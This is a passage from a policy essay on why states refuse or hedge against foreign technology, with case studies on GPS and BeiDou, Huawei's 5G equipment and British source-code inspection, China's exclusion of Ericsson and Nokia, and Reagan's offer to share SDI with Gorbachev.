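There is little evidence that Washington cut off GPS in the two crises that popular accounts use to explain BeiDou and NavIC. If those accounts are right, both systems began as responses to actual denials.

The Chinese story concerns the missiles that China fired into the sea near Taiwan in March 1996. It appears to come from one 2009 interview, reported by Chan in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. A retired senior officer, not named in the article's account of the launches, said that the first missile hit its target but the army lost track of the second and third. Chan presented this as the first time a senior military official had blamed GPS denial.

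Later versions sound more certain. Wilson quotes a retired general in nearly the same words, which suggests the quote comes from the same interview, and reports that the army "concluded" that GPS had failed unexpectedly. RNT Foundation's *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"* attributes the claim to "China". None of these accounts cites a Chinese government finding to support it. Chan's article also links the crisis to Taiwanese president Lee Teng-hui's proposal for "state-to-state" relations, which Lee made in 1999.

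Something may well have gone wrong with the missiles, but American interference is not the only possible cause. Chinese equipment could have failed, or the missiles could have run into the limits that export rules put on civilian receivers, which stop working at very high speed and altitude. Deliberate interference around Taiwan would also have affected ships and airliners, so their logs would be a good place to check. The episode cannot explain why China started BeiDou, which had already begun in 1994, but it could have helped the system's supporters get money to make it global, as the retired officer said.

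The Indian story is weaker. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and India fought for more than two months to remove them. Brown Pundits' *Kargil War* (2014) repeats the usual version, in which the United States refused India's request for GPS data on the area. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) adds that the data would have revealed where the Pakistani army was. GPS cannot do that, because a receiver works out only its own position.

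The Indian air force also used GPS for much of the fighting. Air Marshal Vinod Patney, who commanded the air campaign, recalled that only one squadron had GPS at the start, so the air force bought hand-held sets "from the market" and fitted them in its aircraft (quoted in Lambeth, *Airpower at 18,000'*, 2012). Pilots used them to bomb from heights that shoulder-fired missiles could not reach. Pakistan's director of air operations described the same improvised method.

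The civilian signal was therefore working over Kargil in 1999, with the deliberate error still in it. India may have asked for something else, such as the encrypted military signal, satellite photographs or maps. Refusing any of those would have been withholding, not a denial of GPS. Ajey Lele, of an Indian defence institute, looked into the question and found no public official information about an American refusal (Lele, 2016). Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces the story to a newspaper article of 5 April 2014, the day after India launched its second navigation satellite, when journalists had reason to look for a stirring account of why the country needed one.

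American or Indian archives may yet show that a request was made and refused. But neither government needed a secret incident to learn that the United States could degrade GPS, because it openly did so to all civilian users worldwide until 2000.

### Why nobody gave up GPS

All three builders hedged, using GPS while making an alternative. Refusing it would have gained them almost nothing.

A modern receiver can use several systems at once. Their signals are similar enough for one chip to handle, and adding a system requires some software development but little extra hardware, according to Wilson. By 2015 almost 60 per cent of available receivers and chips supported at least two systems, and all of those included GPS. Using several systems also gives a receiver more satellites, which helps in cities, where tall buildings block part of the sky.

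A phone that receives GPS can also receive BeiDou, so China could build a market for its own system without keeping the American one out. AI chips are different because each Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys can replace a sale by Huawei. The Chinese government subsidised BeiDou receivers and, from 2013, required them in heavy trucks in some provinces, but the devices could use GPS too. Adoption was slow. GPS still had 95 per cent of the Chinese receiver market in 2010, and BeiDou had about 120,000 users in 2012 on a system designed for 800,000. Even Chinese military units seemed to turn to GPS when they needed a more precise position, according to Pollpeter and colleagues.

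GPS also carries less risk of a hidden function than most foreign technology, because an ordinary receiver sends nothing back to the satellites. Industry specialists Wilson interviewed knew of no practical way to deliver malicious software through a navigation signal. A spy could still tamper with the receiver, but a country can buy receivers from another supplier.

The payoff model above assumed that a home product always works. NavIC has not always worked, and in July 2019 a ground fault took down Galileo's positioning service for about a week. Most users didn't notice because their phones kept using GPS. A foreign system can back up a home system, just as a home system can back up a foreign one. If two systems each failed one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would be down on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years.

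A second satellite system protects a state if the owner of the first cuts off access, but it protects much less against jamming by a nearby enemy. The 2004 agreement made GPS and Galileo easy to combine by putting their main civilian signals on the same frequency, so one jammer can block both. To withstand jamming, a state's forces need encrypted signals, better antennas or navigation that doesn't use satellites.

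The military case for states to build their own satellite navigation systems is stronger than the civilian one. A driver who loses GPS for a day can use a map, but an army whose missiles miss may lose the war. The states that built their own systems therefore cared most about encrypted services, which foreign states would not share, and could let civilians keep using GPS. NDU Press (2022) describes countries as "simply unwilling to rely on each other" for satellite navigation. This is largely right for armed forces, but civilians everywhere rely on several countries' systems at once.

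### BeiDou as an export

China now offers BeiDou to other countries, as the United States offered GPS to China, and some of them want an alternative to GPS for the same reason China did. *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* (Baar, 2024) reports that China has signed agreements with many countries to expand BeiDou's use, including for military purposes. Pakistan's armed forces reportedly have access to the restricted signal. In September 2026 officials opened a base in Hunan province to develop overseas projects (People's Daily Online, *China pushes BeiDou navigation system deeper into global markets*, 2026). The Chinese government wants the industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $149 billion, within five years (Yicai Global, *China Pushes Wider Use of Homegrown GPS Rival*, 2026).

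Iran has the clearest motive to switch. After its war with Israel in June 2025, a deputy communications minister said that GPS disruption was pushing the country towards alternatives such as BeiDou. An opinion column, Zvina (2026), *BeiDou's breakthrough*, claims that Iran's air power no longer depends on GPS, but firmer evidence is lacking. Even if the claim is true, Iran has replaced one foreign-owned system with another. Iran also plans a national navigation system, according to the state outlet PressTV's *Iran developing homegrown Google Earth alternative, national navigation system* (2026). India's difficulties suggest that this will take many years even for a country that can buy atomic clocks abroad, which sanctions make hard for Iran.

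The Belfer Center's *China's BeiDou* warns that countries which rely on the Chinese system may become more vulnerable to Beijing. The risk depends on how they use it. Adding BeiDou to phones that already use GPS and Galileo gives China almost no leverage, since losing one signal would make little difference. But if a country's missiles need BeiDou's encrypted signal, Beijing could make them inaccurate at any time by changing the encryption keys.

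Baar argues that the agreement between Washington and Beijing to make their civilian signals interoperable has reduced the strategic value of GPS, because it makes switching to BeiDou easy. In Hirschman's terms, the influence effect has shrunk for both countries. The United States gave up some leverage over civilian users, but other governments now have less reason to reject GPS.

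## Telecom equipment: Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia

The outright refusals covered so far came from China and Iran, which both distrust the United States. In mobile networks China is the supplier, and the United States, Australia, Britain and several EU countries shut Huawei's equipment out of their newest networks.

To reassure governments, Huawei let British inspectors read its source code, offered to promise in writing not to spy, and proposed handing its 5G technology to an American company. The case is therefore a good test of whether inspection can persuade a wary government to accept foreign technology.

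Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea together held 96 per cent of the world market for radio network equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE* (Shabeer, 2026). A country that excludes the Chinese companies has three large suppliers left.

### Why network equipment creates lasting dependence

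A mobile network consists of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and a core, the central computers that identify customers and route their calls and data. Operators keep this equipment for years and rely on the supplier's software throughout. The supplier sends updates to repair flaws, and its engineers often log in remotely to find faults. Operators need the updates because attackers could exploit known flaws, but installing them lets the supplier change how the network behaves long after the purchase.

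Even a friendly supplier can cause an outage. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for about a day at O2, one of Britain's largest operators. Up to 32 million people lost service.

Changing supplier is expensive. The first 5G networks ran on top of existing 4G ones, and in practice the 4G and 5G base stations usually had to come from the same company. An operator with Huawei 4G equipment that wanted another company's 5G often had to replace its 4G equipment.

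A hidden function is also hard to rule out, because inspectors who find nothing may have missed it. Network software runs to millions of lines, and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary programming mistake. Mobile networks also contain a wiretapping function for the police, so a spy may only need a way to switch it on. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on this function in Ericsson equipment at Vodafone Greece and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. There is no sign that Ericsson helped them, so buying from a trusted company does not remove the risk.

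### What Huawei offered

| Offer | What Huawei proposed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| British evaluation centre, 2010 | security-cleared staff would examine its products and source code at its expense | inspectors found serious defects but no sign of Chinese state interference; Britain banned Huawei from 5G in 2020 |
| Source-code inspection elsewhere | access for Australia, offered in 2012; centres in Bonn (2018) and Brussels (2019) | Australia banned Huawei from 5G in 2018; Germany and Belgium later restricted it |
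| "No-spy" agreement, 2019 | a signed commitment that its equipment had no backdoors | neither Britain nor Germany signed one |
| 5G licence, 2019 | an American company could buy its patents, source code and production know-how | no company bought it |

Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, offered the no-spy agreement in London in May 2019. The Chinese government would not have been a party to it, so a government that feared Beijing would order Huawei to spy had little reason to think the agreement would prevent this.

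Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, made the 5G offer that September. For a one-time fee, an American company would get everything it needed to make the equipment and could rewrite the code, so that neither Huawei nor Beijing would have any control over it. Ren was offering to help the United States start producing the equipment itself, unlike the fuel exporters, who had asked Iran to give up its own production.

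The United States no longer had a large maker of radio equipment to take up the offer, and the buyer would have inherited any flaws already in the code. Robert Strayer, a State Department official, dismissed the offer as unrealistic for that reason. Washington had put Huawei under trade sanctions four months earlier, so Ren had a strong interest in making a generous gesture. Still, it was Huawei's only offer that would have ended the buyer's dependence on Huawei for updates.

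### What the British inspectors found

British officials had been managing the risks of Huawei equipment since about 2003. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. After a parliamentary committee criticised how much control Huawei had over it, the government created an Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

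In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its 2018 report was the first in which it could not give that assurance, according to Telecoms Tech News (2019).

The HCSEC Oversight Board published the most damaging findings in March 2019, in its *Annual Report 2019*. The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018 and evaluated 39 products that year. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators, including default passwords, weak encryption and errors that would let an outsider crash the equipment. Some flaws it had reported earlier remained in newer versions. The board saw "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

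More than eight years after the centre opened, the inspectors also could not be sure that the code they had examined was the code in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary code that the equipment runs. To confirm that the two match, inspectors build the product from the source code themselves and check that the result is equivalent to what the supplier shipped. Huawei's process for building software was so disorderly that the centre had managed this for only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, in a version that no British operator could use.

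The board noted that matching the two kinds of code does not assure security. A match proves only that the inspectors have the right code to search.

The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference", though a range of attackers could exploit them. Huawei said it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software, but in the board's view it had no plan for spending the money.

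The findings are unusually credible because the board, which included a Huawei executive, agreed the report unanimously. However, they do not show that Huawei's equipment was worse than its competitors'. Ericsson and Nokia had no equivalent centre in Britain, so nobody had published a comparable count of their flaws.

The board also argued that finding so many problems was a sign that the arrangement was working, because the NCSC now understood the equipment well enough to direct repairs in an emergency. That made the Huawei equipment already in Britain easier to manage, but the board warned that new products would be harder to manage.

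### From a capped role to removal

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in 5G networks. Operators had to keep its equipment out of the core and away from sensitive sites, and could use it for no more than 35 per cent of the rest of the network. Officials worried about depending on Huawei and also about depending on Ericsson and Nokia alone, and the cap reduced both risks. Britain had no domestic supplier to fall back on, so this was partial acceptance rather than hedging.

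The Trump administration wanted a full ban and had warned that it might limit intelligence sharing with countries that used Huawei. Many Conservative members of parliament agreed, and in March 38 of them voted to remove Huawei by the end of 2022, cutting the government's majority to 24.

On 15 May the US Commerce Department changed its export controls so that chipmakers anywhere needed a licence to use American equipment to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei relied on a Taiwanese manufacturer that used such equipment. The NCSC reviewed the consequences and concluded that Huawei would have to switch to chips whose security Britain could not vouch for. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* was delayed partly because of the "significant analytic effort" that the sanctions required, according to its foreword.

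On 14 July 2020 the UK government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove any they already had by the end of 2027. It expected the ban and its January decision together to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The sanctions created a real security problem for Britain, because inspectors who barely coped with Huawei's known products would have had to start again on new ones. The sanctions also gave ministers a technical reason to do what their allies and their own party wanted. The Observer reported that officials privately told Huawei that geopolitics had played a part. Relations with China had also worsened that summer over Beijing's new security law for Hong Kong.

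Nothing the inspectors found between January and July explains the change. Britain had known about the defects when it accepted Huawei in January. The Oversight Board's report that autumn found that the centre had become more capable, though it still gave only limited assurance, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

Buyers also face a risk beyond those in the payoff model above, that a third country will act against a willing supplier. Huawei was willing to keep supplying Britain, but the United States controlled the machines that made Huawei's chips. It used that control against Huawei, and Britain then turned Huawei down.

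### Australia's reasoning

Australia had imposed a ban two years earlier by a different route. On 23 August 2018 its government told operators that they might fail to protect their 5G networks if they used suppliers likely to be "subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflict with Australian law. The statement did not name Huawei or China, but it clearly applied to both, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work.

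In older networks, the Australian government argued, an operator could keep a distrusted supplier out of the core and confine it to the base stations. 5G networks can move some core functions closer to the base stations to respond faster, so the Australians concluded that a threat anywhere in the network would threaten all of it. British officials disagreed, arguing that a core function is still a core function wherever it is located, so an operator can still keep Huawei away from it.

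Simeon Gilding, then an official at the Australian Signals Directorate, later wrote that his team had tried and failed to design controls that would stop a hostile state from getting into a network through its national supplier. Huawei had also offered to build a testing centre in Australia. But testing covers only the current software, and the Australians were worried about what Beijing might order Huawei to put in a later update.

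Australia's decision is the clearest evidence that governments refused Huawei out of fear of a hidden function. Australia had no maker of mobile network equipment to protect, and the ban cost its operators money. In January 2019 one of them, TPG, cancelled a new mobile network it had planned to build with Huawei equipment. Alliance politics probably mattered too, but Australia acted before Washington's campaign against Huawei in Europe peaked.

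The Australian case also fits the payoff model. A state loses little by refusing a product if another supplier's is nearly as good, so a modest fear of harm is enough to make it refuse. Ericsson and Nokia sold equipment comparable to Huawei's, though often at a higher price.

### The European Union in 2026

The EU is harder to interpret because it is home to Ericsson and Nokia, which gain when Huawei loses. In 2020 it adopted a "toolbox" of voluntary 5G security measures, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had used it to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. Germany compromised in 2024. Its operators agreed to remove Chinese parts from the 5G core by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the network by the end of 2029, while keeping much of the hardware.

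On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions compulsory. Mobile operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' components from the key parts of their networks within 36 months of the EU publishing a list of those suppliers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

The cost is in dispute. The Commission estimated €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) reports that GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body, put the total at €30 billion to €40 billion in a study commissioned by European operators. Much of the gap arises because the GSMA included fixed broadband and the lines between sites, which the Commission left out. For mobile networks alone, the industry's figure is €16 billion to €22 billion, about 60 to 70 per cent above the Commission's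 three-year total. The operators would pay, so they have an interest in a high estimate, but they also know what equipment they own.

In September the chief executives of 17 operators warned publicly about the €40 billion figure, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). They argued that the work could use up the money for new 5G and 6G networks and interrupt service, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). That figure is the top of the GSMA's range and three to four times the Commission's total of roughly €10 billion to €13 billion.

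Member states have since softened the proposal. They want the 36-month deadline to depend on the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). In late November they also dropped a power to designate whole countries as cyber security risks, reportedly because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, but kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis objected that not naming adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

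Dropping the country list may change little for Huawei, because regulators can still name the company. A flexible deadline would matter more, because an operator that can wait until its equipment wears out avoids most of the extra cost. The proposal is not yet law.

### China's limits on Ericsson and Nokia

China once depended on foreign network equipment and worked for decades to end that dependence. In 2000 the International Telecommunication Union accepted a Chinese design, TD-SCDMA, as one of the world's standards for 3G. Japan launched 3G in 2001, but the Chinese government held back 3G licences until January 2009, partly to give the Chinese technology time to mature.

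When the government issued the licences, it told China Mobile, the largest operator, to use the Chinese standard and gave its two smaller rivals foreign ones. This hedged the country's risk but put China Mobile at a disadvantage. Few phones worked with its network, and it could not sell an iPhone made for its network until January 2014. Foreign companies also held many of the patents behind the Chinese standard. But the policy gave Chinese manufacturers a large protected market and experience that they used in 4G.

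Ericsson and Nokia still won Chinese contracts in those years, but have since lost almost all of them. Their combined share of the Chinese market has dropped from 12 to 4 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Restricts Use of Nokia and Ericsson Equipment in Domestic Telecom Networks*. Nokia's sales in Greater China fell from nearly €2.2 billion in 2018 to €913 million in 2025, according to *裁员1600人！诺基亚关闭中国研发中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Asia Times reports that Nokia is closing nearly all its remaining mainland sites by the end of 2026.

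China has not published a ban on Ericsson or Nokia equipment, but the companies can lose contracts there without ever receiving a refusal. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip, was subjecting their contracts to "black box" security reviews. According to Dey's *China curbs use of Nokia and Ericsson in telecoms networks, FT reports*, the companies do not learn how officials assess their equipment, and state buyers want details of every component and the share made in China. Firstpost reports that a review can take three months or more and that Chinese competitors do not face the same scrutiny.

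Tommi Uitto, then Nokia's head of mobile networks, said high-ranking officials had confirmed verbally to the company that China was excluding Western manufacturers in the name of national security, according to TelecomTV's *Nokia's Uitto warns of China ban*. He had a reason to stress the point, because he was also urging the European Commission to get tougher on Huawei so that Nokia could replace it, but the sales figures support his claim.

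Retaliation explains part of the decline. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020. In a large tender the following summer, Ericsson's share of China Mobile's 5G orders fell from about 11 per cent to about 2 per cent. Nokia, whose home country had not imposed a similar ban, won about 4 per cent after winning nothing in the earlier round. Ericsson's chief executive had lobbied against the Swedish ban because he feared this outcome.

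But Nokia's Chinese business later collapsed too, so retaliation against Sweden cannot be the only reason. China is also unlikely to be protecting an infant industry, since Huawei is the largest company in the market. The simplest explanation is that China now loses almost nothing by excluding foreign suppliers, so even a mild worry about their equipment is enough reason to do it. Huawei and ZTE can replace Ericsson and Nokia completely, whereas China rations Nvidia's chips rather than excluding them because Chinese chips are worse.

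### India's domestic 4G system

India refused Chinese equipment before it had a replacement of its own. After a deadly clash with Chinese soldiers on the disputed border in June 2020, the government told the state-owned operator BSNL not to use Chinese equipment in its 4G upgrade. BSNL cancelled its tender and waited for an Indian system, which a group led by Tata Consultancy Services built with a core network from a government laboratory.

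Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched BSNL's 4G system in September 2025, on nearly 98,000 sites. Airtel, a private competitor, had started 4G in 2012. By 2025 BSNL had only about 8 per cent of India's mobile customers, though its decline had begun well before 2020.

India's private operators kept buying from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. India is therefore hedging by using both its own system and suppliers it trusts, while refusing Chinese ones. A single operator bore most of the cost of the domestic programme, as in China's 3G networks.

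### How far inspection reduced distrust

British inspection replaced a vague suspicion of Huawei with a detailed list of faults, and reduced the suspicion that Beijing had planted them. It probably helped Huawei stay. Britain accepted Huawei's equipment, with conditions, for almost ten years after the centre opened, while Australia never accepted it for 5G. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei's equipment was already widely used in Britain's networks by 2010, and removing it would have been expensive in any case.

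Inspection did not produce lasting trust, partly because the inspectors found so many problems. A supplier with excellent software might have done better, but even a perfect result could not have shown what a future update might contain or what the Chinese government might one day demand. To deal with those risks, a buyer needs control over updates. Germany is trying to get that control by replacing the management software, and Ren offered it to the United States.

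Huawei replies that it is a private company owned by its employees, that nobody has produced evidence of a backdoor it planted for Beijing, and that it would refuse an order to spy. It also cites a Chinese law firm's opinion that Chinese law does not let the government force companies to install backdoors. Critics answer that a Chinese company could hardly defy the Communist Party in court, whatever the law allows. The absence of a known backdoor is evidence in Huawei's favour, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a future war, when Beijing would have much more reason to use one.

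Beijing's replies have addressed both trust and trade. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. In June 2026 China complained at the World Trade Organization that the EU was judging companies by "non-technical risks", according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). The next month a Chinese trade body said the EU's measures went beyond what security required, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026).

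China is right that the EU would be judging Huawei partly by its nationality. European officials would defend this on the grounds that where a company is based determines which laws it must obey. China treats Ericsson and Nokia in much the same way, though the EU, unlike China, has published a draft that the other side can challenge. Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, has asked why Europe should let high-risk suppliers in when China keeps his company out.

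Beijing's best argument comes from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, which showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers and tampered with American-made routers on their way to foreign customers. Both sides therefore have reason to believe that an intelligence agency would exploit a supplier's equipment if it could, and neither has offered the other inspection rights that would rule that out.

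## Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to let Soviet scientists visit American laboratories working on a defence against nuclear missiles. He said the United States would share the defence if it worked. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, turned him down.

Gorbachev's rejection of the offer was only partly a refusal of technology, because the United States was promising to share a missile defence it did not have, and its export controls would probably have barred the transfer.

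### Why a shield could look like preparation for an attack

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find out whether the United States could use interceptors, lasers and other devices, some of them in space, to shoot down ballistic missiles. White House talking points quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* described several layers of defence that would hit missiles as they climbed, coasted and came down. A planning study proposed spending $25 billion over five years before anyone decided whether to deploy a system, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

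Until then, each superpower had deterred the other by being able to retaliate. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they had agreed to keep their missile defences very small so that retaliatory missiles would get through.

Even a leaky shield could upset this arrangement. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 10,000 warheads and one side builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. If the other side fires all of its warheads, 1,000 land and the shield has saved very little. But if the shielded side strikes first and leaves its enemy with 500 warheads, only 50 land in reply. That would still be a catastrophe, but the shield is far more useful if its owner strikes first.

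When Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985, he argued that a shield made sense only as protection against a retaliatory strike, because scientists had told him that any shield could be pierced, according to the American summary in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985). He also feared that weapons in space could hit targets on the ground. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, accepted part of the argument and told his Soviet counterpart that a one-sided move to defence would be destabilising.

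Reagan's answer was to share missile defence with the Soviet Union. If both countries had shields and were getting rid of their missiles, neither could hope to attack and escape the consequences.

### The offer and the milk factories

Days after announcing SDI, Reagan told journalists that a future president could offer the Soviet Union the same defence, to prove that nobody needed to keep the missiles. At Geneva he made the offer to Gorbachev in person. He proposed that neither side would deploy a defence before the other, and that in the meantime each would open its laboratories to the other's scientists.

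Gorbachev said he would open laboratories only after a ban on space weapons. He also doubted that Reagan would share the research, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985).

Reagan repeated the offer in a letter in July 1986 and again when he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. On the afternoon of 11 October he proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Near the end of the session Gorbachev said he could not take this seriously, because the Americans would not give his country "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories", according to the American notes in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said that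 sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits.

*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) quotes the last item on Gorbachev's list as "milking machines". Savranskaya and Blanton found no direct contradictions between the American and Soviet transcripts of the summit.

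The next morning, according to the National Security Archive's record, Reagan said that the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", because a technology that everyone had would threaten nobody. The talks broke down that evening over a different issue, Gorbachev's demand that SDI be confined to laboratories for ten years, which Reagan rejected. Reagan said in that last session that the Soviets could have the defence if they wanted it, but the final American draft, also published by the National Security Archive, let either side deploy defences after ten years and did not mention sharing.

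### Whether Washington had a way to share

George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, developed the first detailed scheme with a CIA official in the autumn of 1985. It would have the two superpowers jointly control a space-based defence. Keyworth and the official considered adding a paragraph on the technology required but decided it would confuse the reader. The official explained in a note, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, that "this is a political proposal".

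An interagency group then studied Keyworth's idea. In July 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, reported "a number of serious deficiencies" to Reagan in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets*. Depending on how the two countries ran the system, the Soviet Union could either secretly get round the system or learn enough to develop countermeasures.

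The group had no better scheme ready. It had identified a range of possible methods, from sharing research results to sharing the defence technology itself, and drawn up criteria for judging them. For example, a method had to be verifiable and not vulnerable to countermeasures. It also had to be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, which existed largely to keep advanced technology away from the Soviet Union. On 18 July, Poindexter's staff gave him the memorandum to sign. Reagan's letter to Gorbachev repeating the offer is dated 25 July.

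Officials were still comparing methods the following February, four months after Reykjavik. Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Poindexter, described the main difficulty to Reagan in *Sharing the Benefits of Strategic Defense*. He imagined an international body that would control the space-based part of the defence and check it with test launches. To be sure that nobody had rigged the system, Moscow would probably need to see its computer programs. Soviet engineers could use what they learned to defeat it, and would also find out how American satellites detected launches.

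British inspectors could read Huawei's source code without making the company's equipment useless, but a thorough Soviet inspection of the missile shield would have weakened it, because the shield was meant to stop Soviet missiles. Abolishing the missiles first, as Reagan wanted, would have made inspection less dangerous. But the shield would then have been insurance against cheating, and a country that cheated would have gained the most from knowing how it worked.

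Reagan's advisers also disagreed with him about what the United States was offering. At Reykjavik he had said everyone would have access to the technology. In February 1987 Shultz reminded colleagues that the offer covered the benefits, "not the technology", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told the same meeting that the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some".

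| What "sharing" could mean | Who put it forward | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open laboratories | Reagan, 1985 | Gorbachev wanted a ban on space weapons first |
| Joint US-Soviet control | Keyworth, 1985 | Moscow could learn how to beat the system |
| International control | Reagan, 1987 | Moscow would need to see the software, with the same risk |
| Access to the technology | Reagan, at Reykjavik | it conflicted with American technology transfer policy |
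| Abolishing ballistic missiles | Shultz, 1987 | it gave Moscow no shield |

### Export controls and the offer's credibility

Gorbachev's list of goods referred to real disputes. Since about 1950 the United States and its allies had used a committee known as CoCom to keep militarily useful goods, including many computer-controlled machine tools, from the Soviet bloc. Washington had controlled sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union since 1978 and tightened the rules after Poland imposed martial law in December 1981. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline, much as Washington later put pressure on Huawei's chipmakers. He gave up after a few months of protest from allies. Gorbachev was probably exaggerating about dairy equipment, since it had little military use.

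The export controls made the offer hard to believe, since a government that worried about how a drill might help the Soviet economy would presumably worry more about sharing SDI's advanced sensors, computers and lasers. The president also could not settle the matter alone, because a treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate and the departments that ran the controls would have had to reverse their policy.

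Americans made the same objection. Walter Mondale, Reagan's Democratic opponent in the 1984 election, said in a televised debate that the United States had long restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet Union and that sharing America's most advanced work was unacceptable.

The comparison has a weakness, because selling a drill to a rival helps the rival, while sharing a defence might make both sides safer. A government could sensibly refuse one and offer the other. Reagan's appeal to self-interest rested on this distinction, but it holds only if the technology has no other use, and lasers and fast computers had many other military uses. Sharing locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, the subject of the next section, might also make both sides safer.

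### Ten years and three elections

Even a believable offer would have been for a defence that was at least years away. Reagan told Gorbachev at Geneva that it would be years before anyone knew whether one was possible. Under the Reykjavik proposals, neither side could deploy one before the end of 1996. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, and three presidential elections would take place before deployment was allowed.

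Georgy Korniyenko, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, raised this at Geneva. He asked how other countries could expect an American administration 10 or 15 years later, once the weapons existed, to keep the current one's promise. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, conceded that no administration could bind the next, but said there was reason for confidence because both sides had kept observing an arms agreement after it expired. Six months later Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits on strategic weapons, citing Soviet violations.

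Shultz gave Korniyenko a better answer. He argued that the United States would want to share because a one-sided defence would be unstable, and instability was bad for Americans too. That reason could also persuade later presidents, but not one who thought the United States would be safest as the only country with a shield.

Under the bargain, Moscow would have had to accept SDI testing and start cutting its missiles immediately, while it waited for the shared defence. Iran later balked at a deal that required it to hand over its uranium a year before it received reactor fuel, even though France already knew how to make that fuel and the US did not yet know how to build the defence Reagan was offering.

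### What acceptance would have conceded

Gorbachev's main aim was to stop or restrict SDI, and a treaty to share it would have meant accepting that the programme should go ahead. Reagan wanted that acceptance. He told advisers in February 1987 that he had wanted an agreement in advance so that it was clear the Soviets "agreed we could go forward". Soviet consent would also have helped him with Congress, which was threatening to cut SDI's funding. He told the same meeting that if the programme had an international agreement behind it, "I would love to see Congress try to cut the funds".

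Reagan therefore made his offer on the unusual condition that Gorbachev drop his objection to an American programme, whereas European governments had asked Iran to give up its own. At Reykjavik Gorbachev asked why he should "sign on blindly to SDI". When Shultz read out a proposal to discuss a cooperative transition to defences, Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviets did not recognise the concept.

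Gorbachev also had little use for a share in SDI. His scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could beat a missile defence cheaply, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, and he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would respond with something different from SDI. The Soviet Union had interceptors around Moscow and its own research, which Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, judged "roughly comparable" to the American programme in minutes published by the Office of the Historian. If a share in SDI was worth little and accepting it meant dropping his main demand, Gorbachev had good reason to refuse even if he was certain the Americans would deliver.

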